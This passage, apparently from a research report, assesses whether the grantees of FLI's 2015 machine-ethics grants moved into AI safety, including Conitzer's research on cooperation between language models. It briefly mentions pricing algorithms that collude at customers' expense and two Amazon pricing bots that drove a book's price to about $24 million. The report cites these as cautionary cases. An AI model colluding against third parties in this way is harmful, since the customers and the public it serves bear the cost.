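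In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, including Conitzer, tested which arrangements get language models to cooperate. They told six models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, each to maximize its own points. The models played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player has an incentive not to.

One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Before playing, the players can sign a contract that requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2 points. Under the contract, defecting against a cooperator is worth 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector is worth 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

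In the experiment, each model proposed a contract, and the players chose one by approval voting. The researchers also tried repeating the game, showing players each other's past behavior, and letting players hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan. In the table, 0% means the payoff if everyone defects and 100% the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows results after a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

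| Arrangement | Average payoff | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including past partners' histories | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, player's own history only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repeated game | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The large differences surprised the researchers, because they had proved that repetition, the fuller kind of reputation, mediators and contracts could all support full cooperation between rational players. The proof does not rule out bad outcomes, because everyone defecting also remains stable under each arrangement. The researchers ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for particular pairs.

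Contracts may be harder to use outside such games, because somebody has to enforce them and the players need a form of payment that they both value.

Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic", a large change from the Duke project's attempt to build ethics into game theory. They argue that training models to be moral works only if users and companies choose to do it, whereas a good contract gives even selfish agents a reason to cooperate. However, cooperation between AI agents can harm other people. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention pricing algorithms that collude, which would benefit the companies using them at their customers' expense.

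## Where the grantees went and whether they stayed in AI safety

Conitzer's current work on cooperation between AI agents is a kind of AI safety research. Whether the other machine ethics grantees stayed in the field depends on what counts as staying. If any effort to prevent serious harm from AI counts, nearly everyone in AI ethics works on safety. A stricter approach asks four questions about what a person did after the grant:

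- Does the work address harm from very capable AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks?
- Did funders who worry about such harm pay for it?
- Did it appear where safety researchers publish and speak, or did the person work with them?
- Does the person describe it as AI safety?

The first question matters most because the answers to the others can be misleading. AI companies pay for many kinds of research, for example, and people tend to describe their work to suit whoever is asking.

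The table covers 13 investigators: three from Duke, the five members of Rossi's team, Wooldridge and Boddington from Oxford, and Weld, Weller and Sotala. Several verdicts are judgment calls. "None known" means only that there is no public sign of such work or funding.

| Investigator | Field in 2015 | Work on very capable AI | Safety funders | Safety venues or colleagues | Own description | Result by 2026 |
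|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer | Game theory, social choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cooperative AI, existential safety | Moved into AI safety |
| Sinnott-Armstrong | Moral philosophy | Little | OpenAI, perhaps | Some | Moral AI | Stayed in machine ethics |
| Schaich Borg | Neuroscience | Little | OpenAI, perhaps | Some | Moral AI | Stayed in machine ethics |
| Rossi | Constraints, preferences | Little | None known | Some | AI ethics | AI ethics |
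| Greene | Moral psychology | None known | None known | Apparently signed a 2023 statement | Psychology | Own field |
| Tasioulas | Ethics, human rights | Little | None known | Few | AI ethics | AI ethics |
| Venable | Constraints, preferences | None known | None known | Few | AI reasoning | Own field |
| Williams | Planning, space robots | None known | None known | Few | Autonomous systems | Own field |
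| Weld | Planning, machine learning | None known | None known | Few | Human-AI interaction | Own field |
| Weller | Machine learning | Partly | None known | Yes | Trustworthy machine learning | On the edge of AI safety |
| Wooldridge | Multi-agent systems | No | None known | Few | Doubts existential risk | Own field |
| Boddington | Philosophy | Little | None known | Few | AI ethics | AI ethics |
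| Sotala | AI safety | Yes, until about 2018 | Yes | Yes | AI risk, later psychology | Stayed some years, then mostly left |

### Conitzer's change of subject

In 2016, Conitzer did not seem worried about extinction. He said that AI as flexible as a person was still quite far away, but that to computer scientists this might mean only decades, and that it made sense to think a little ahead. The remark in Kumar's profile that rogue AI would not be a threat for a long time is the interviewer's paraphrase, and it is less cautious than Conitzer's own words.

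In May 2023, he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signature is almost certainly genuine, since the organizers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

Conitzer also appears to have signed a more demanding letter two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The evidence for this is weaker, since his name is on a blog's copy of the signatory list, Careersettler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). Supporting the statement did not require supporting a pause. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s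 dangers* (2023) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had criticized the letter before he signed the statement.

Conitzer's work and funding are better evidence than a signed statement, which takes little effort. In 2022 he left Duke for Carnegie Mellon University to lead the new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave the lab $500,000 and the Center on Emerging Risk Research gave $3 million. The money for both grants probably came from the center. According to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, the foundation started with $15 million from the center, which has since become Macroscopic Ventures.

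FLI now profiles researchers who work on "AI existential safety" and asks each of them why they care about it. In his profile, *Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer says that AI systems will increasingly deal with each other directly, with little chance for people to step in, and may fail to cooperate. He doesn't mention extinction or moral judgment.

In a December 2023 talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Conitzer presented the paper he wrote with Oesterheld and gave examples of such failures. In one, two Amazon sellers used software to price the same book about flies. One program always charged slightly less than its competitor and the other charged about 1.27 times as much, so each round of updates raised both prices by roughly a quarter, until the book cost about $24 million. The harm was small, but Conitzer worried about similar interactions in electrical grids, cybersecurity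 and war, and between AI systems with broad abilities. He was worried about harm from very capable AI, though not from the rogue superintelligence he had dismissed in 2016.

Vincent Conitzer continued to work on ethics after he took up safety. His Carnegie Mellon University page lists a second post, as head of technical AI engagement at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and an article on whether responsibility should affect who gets a kidney. In 2024 he gave talks on social choice for AI alignment and for "AI ethics and safety". He told Fortune, in comments about the misuse of AI tools, that researchers still had a limited understanding of generative AI and that current methods could not ensure its safety.

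### Moral AI with new funders

Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg continued the original Duke project more directly. According to Duke University's *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*, they and Conitzer received $205,147 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation in 2018, slightly more than FLI's grant. The money was for using AI to improve people's moral judgment, one of the hopes in the team's proposal to FLI.

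OpenAI then gave Duke $1 million, five times the FLI grant, for algorithms that can predict people's moral judgments, according to eWeek's *OpenAI funding AI morality research*. Sinnott-Armstrong led the project and Schaich Borg was co-investigator. Duke University's *Making Moral AI* dates the grant from July 2022 to June 2026, but heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* describes a three-year grant ending in 2025. An extension would explain the difference.

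It is hard to decide whether OpenAI's money counts as safety funding. OpenAI has to make its models behave acceptably, so it has an interest in predicting what people will consider wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong reportedly said he was not allowed to talk about the work, so outsiders can judge it only by what the team has published. The kidney studies that OpenAI helped pay for are useful to anyone who trains AI on human judgments, but they are not about systems that might escape human control.

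OpenAI's money also pays for projects with no particular connection to safety. In one of them, Sinnott-Armstrong is on a team building a voice-based assistant that helps researchers from different disciplines understand each other's jargon (Duke University, *Deep Tech Duke funds four AI metascience projects through OpenAI partnership*).

### AI ethics and other fields

Rossi became IBM's global leader for AI ethics. CERN's *Rossi, Francesca* also lists her as a board member of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits, and as president-elect of AAAI, a leading association of AI researchers, where she was president from 2022 to 2024. The same profile puts her on FLI's scientific advisory board, but she already had that role in 2015, so it isn't evidence that the grant brought her closer to AI safety. Her research since then has mostly aimed to help machines respect human limits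 and judgments, and very little of it depends on the machine being more capable than people.

Tasioulas became the first director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, where Conitzer also works. Boddington published a textbook on AI ethics in 2023 and has done research on dementia care. Tasioulas and Boddington still work on moral questions about AI, but mainly on its current effects on people and institutions.

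Four other investigators mostly carried on with the work they were known for:

- Williams kept working at MIT on robots that plan under uncertainty.
- Venable moved from Tulane to Florida and continued to work on constraints and preferences.
- Weld led research on Semantic Scholar, a search tool for scientific papers, and studied how people and AI systems work together.
- Greene studied cooperation between people, including with a quiz game that makes teammates of political opponents.

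Greene is the most interesting of the four because a Joshua Greene of Harvard, presumably the psychologist, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If so, he takes the danger seriously though he hasn't made it his research subject, and a test based only on publications would miss this. The center's page shows several hundred names before a button for more, and Conitzer and Greene are the only two of the 13 among them. Some of the others may appear further down the list, and people can have good reasons not to sign, such as an employer's rules.

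Sotala is the clearest case of a grantee who stayed in AI safety after the grant and then mostly left. He was already in the field when he got the grant, and he wrote more papers about risks from superintelligence in 2017 and 2018, partly for a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering in the future. After that he turned mainly to psychology and became an emotion coach, though he still writes about AI.

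### Weller and Wooldridge on existential risk

Weller and Wooldridge both hold prominent posts in British AI research, but they answer questions about existential risk very differently. FLI profiles Weller among its existential safety researchers. He is a director of research in machine learning at the University of Cambridge and has headed the program on safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Before that he held senior roles in finance.

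In his Future of Life Institute profile, Adrian Weller says he is passionate about making AI safe and ethical. Asked for research related to existential safety, he mentions FLI's workshops in Puerto Rico and Asilomar, other workshops he organized, and his papers on trustworthy machine learning, which deals with matters such as whether systems are fair, reliable and understandable. Some of this would help with very capable systems too, but Weller doesn't claim that his work is mainly about them. FLI had funded him, and it worded its question in a way that invites people to describe their work as existential safety, so the profile is not independent evidence that he moved into that field.

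Wooldridge is openly skeptical of existential risk from AI. In *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about*, a 2023 interview, he said that this threat was overstated and that the harm AI can already do, including deaths, was understated. He also said nobody had ever given him a plausible scenario for how AI might become an existential risk. In *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, he argued to Bi that the subject had crowded out more pressing conversations.

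This is an odd result for FLI, since superintelligence was one of the subjects his team had promised to consider. But his views have reached a large audience. The Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) notes that in 2023 he gave the Royal Institution's televised Christmas Lectures and advised a House of Lords inquiry on language models. His theme for the prize lecture was that the new AI is remarkable but inconsistent, easily led and unable to tell what is true, unlike the coldly logical machines people had expected.

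Wooldridge does worry about accidents. On the day of the lecture, The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) reported that he considered a disaster of this kind "very plausible". The public lost faith in airships after one of them, the Hindenburg, caught fire in 1937. He thought AI companies were under unbearable commercial pressure to release products without testing them rigorously enough. This is a concern about AI safety in the broad sense, and many people in the field would share it. He fails the stricter test because he does not accept that very capable AI poses the special danger that FLI set out to reduce.

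### Students

Rachel Freedman, who developed the Duke team's kidney method, is the best evidence that the grants brought in new people. By 2019 she was a doctoral student at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. She has worked on how machines learn goals from people, sometimes with well-known alignment researchers. The Foresight Institute's *Rachel Freedman* describes the goal of her research as making AI safe and beneficial for society. She passes all four tests more clearly than almost any of the investigators.

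Some of Freedman's later work grew out of problems she met at Duke. CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024) describes a talk in which she discussed the mistakes that follow when developers use a wrong model of how people choose, or learn from several people who know different things. The kidney survey had raised similar difficulties on a much smaller scale. Her journal paper on kidneys with her Duke colleagues came out after she had moved, and its keywords include "human-compatible AI", a phrase also in the name of Russell's center.

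The dates in Freedman's CV complicate the story, however:

| Years | What she did |
|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Co-founded and led the Oxford Existential Risk Society as a visiting student |
| 2016–2017 | Worked in Duke's moral AI lab and wrote her thesis |
| 2017–2019 | Wrote software for financial institutions in London |
| From 2019 | Doctoral research at Berkeley |
| From 2022 | Also advised people on AI safety careers for 80,000 Hours |

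She was therefore interested in existential risk before she joined the Duke lab, and she left research for two years afterwards. The project can't have introduced her to the subject, but it may have helped her a great deal in making a career in AI safety. It gave her a supervisor, a published paper and an honorable mention at a major conference, all of which would strengthen an application to Berkeley.

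Caspar Oesterheld is a similar case. Duke lists him as a graduate member of its moral AI team in 2018–2019, and he later worked in Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon. But he had written about cooperation between AI systems before he went to Duke. He may have influenced Conitzer more than the moral AI project influenced him, since their joint work is much closer to his earlier interests than to kidney exchange. This is only a guess, because Conitzer had also long been interested in the theory of rational choice.

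Other students went into different fields. Yuan Deng, who worked with Conitzer on disarmament games and was on the same moral AI team, went to Google and studied auctions and online markets. Looking only at Freedman and Oesterheld would exaggerate how many students the project sent into AI safety.

### Recruitment or a return to normal

On a favorable reading, the grants recruited people to AI safety. Conitzer, who had called rogue AI a distant worry, went on to run a lab with money from funders concerned about advanced AI. FLI now lists Weller among its existential safety researchers. Two of the Duke team's students became safety researchers, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg got support for their work from an AI company. For about $725,000, the total of the four narrow grants, this would be a good return even if only Conitzer and Freedman would have done something else without the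 grants.

The less favorable reading, that FLI paid for a few years of work and most people then carried on as before, describes the group better. Ten of the 13 investigators ended up in machine ethics, AI ethics or their own earlier fields, and an eleventh, Sotala, mostly left. But this reading is a little unfair to the ethicists. Rossi and Tasioulas took on influential jobs in AI ethics that hardly existed in 2015, and they moved toward the social effects of AI, though not toward superintelligence.

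The grants were also small. A researcher who gets $50,000 or $200,000 over one to three years has little reason to leave an established career, especially with tenure. The people most likely to change direction were students, who had not yet settled on a career, and researchers like Conitzer whose existing skills turned out to fit a safety problem.

The three value-learning grants make the difference between the groups look larger. Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano all signed the 2023 statement, and Evans and Christiano were by then working at organizations devoted to AI safety. But all three were already working on the problem, or on something close to it, when they applied, so their later careers probably reflect FLI's choice of grantees more than the effect of its grants.

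### Why careers do not show cause

FLI selected people who had already shown some interest in making AI beneficial, such as Rossi, Weller and Sotala. Some of them would have stayed close to the subject without a grant, so counting them as recruits would overstate the grants' effect.

Between 2015 and 2023, language models also became far more capable, funding for safety research increased, and many people who never led a 2015 grant began to speak publicly about extinction. Those who signed the statement included Edith Elkind and Nisarg Shah, who work on social choice as Conitzer does, and Rafal Rzepka, who had worked on machine ethics since at least 2005. If researchers like these became concerned without FLI's money, Conitzer might have too.

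A fair test would compare the winners with similar people who did not win. About as many finalists lost as won, so about seven of the losing teams would have been in machine ethics if the field had the same share of both groups. The best comparison would be between teams just above and just below the panel's cutoff, because their proposals were nearly equal in quality and luck would explain much of the difference in their results.

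Even that comparison would be unreliable with so few people. If two of the seven leaders who won grants had moved into AI safety by 2026, and one of seven who were turned down had, the grants would seem to have doubled the rate. But the difference would be one person, who might have moved because of a new job, a persuasive student or the release of ChatGPT.

The grants could also have had more effect than a list of the investigators' posts in 2026 shows. A grant might keep someone in the field for three years instead of one, or persuade a department that the subject is respectable enough for a doctoral thesis. Interviews with the grantees and their students would help, especially about decisions such as Conitzer's move in 2022 and Freedman's return to research in 2019. But people may not know what they would have done without the money, and they have some reason to speak well of a funder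 who took a chance on them.
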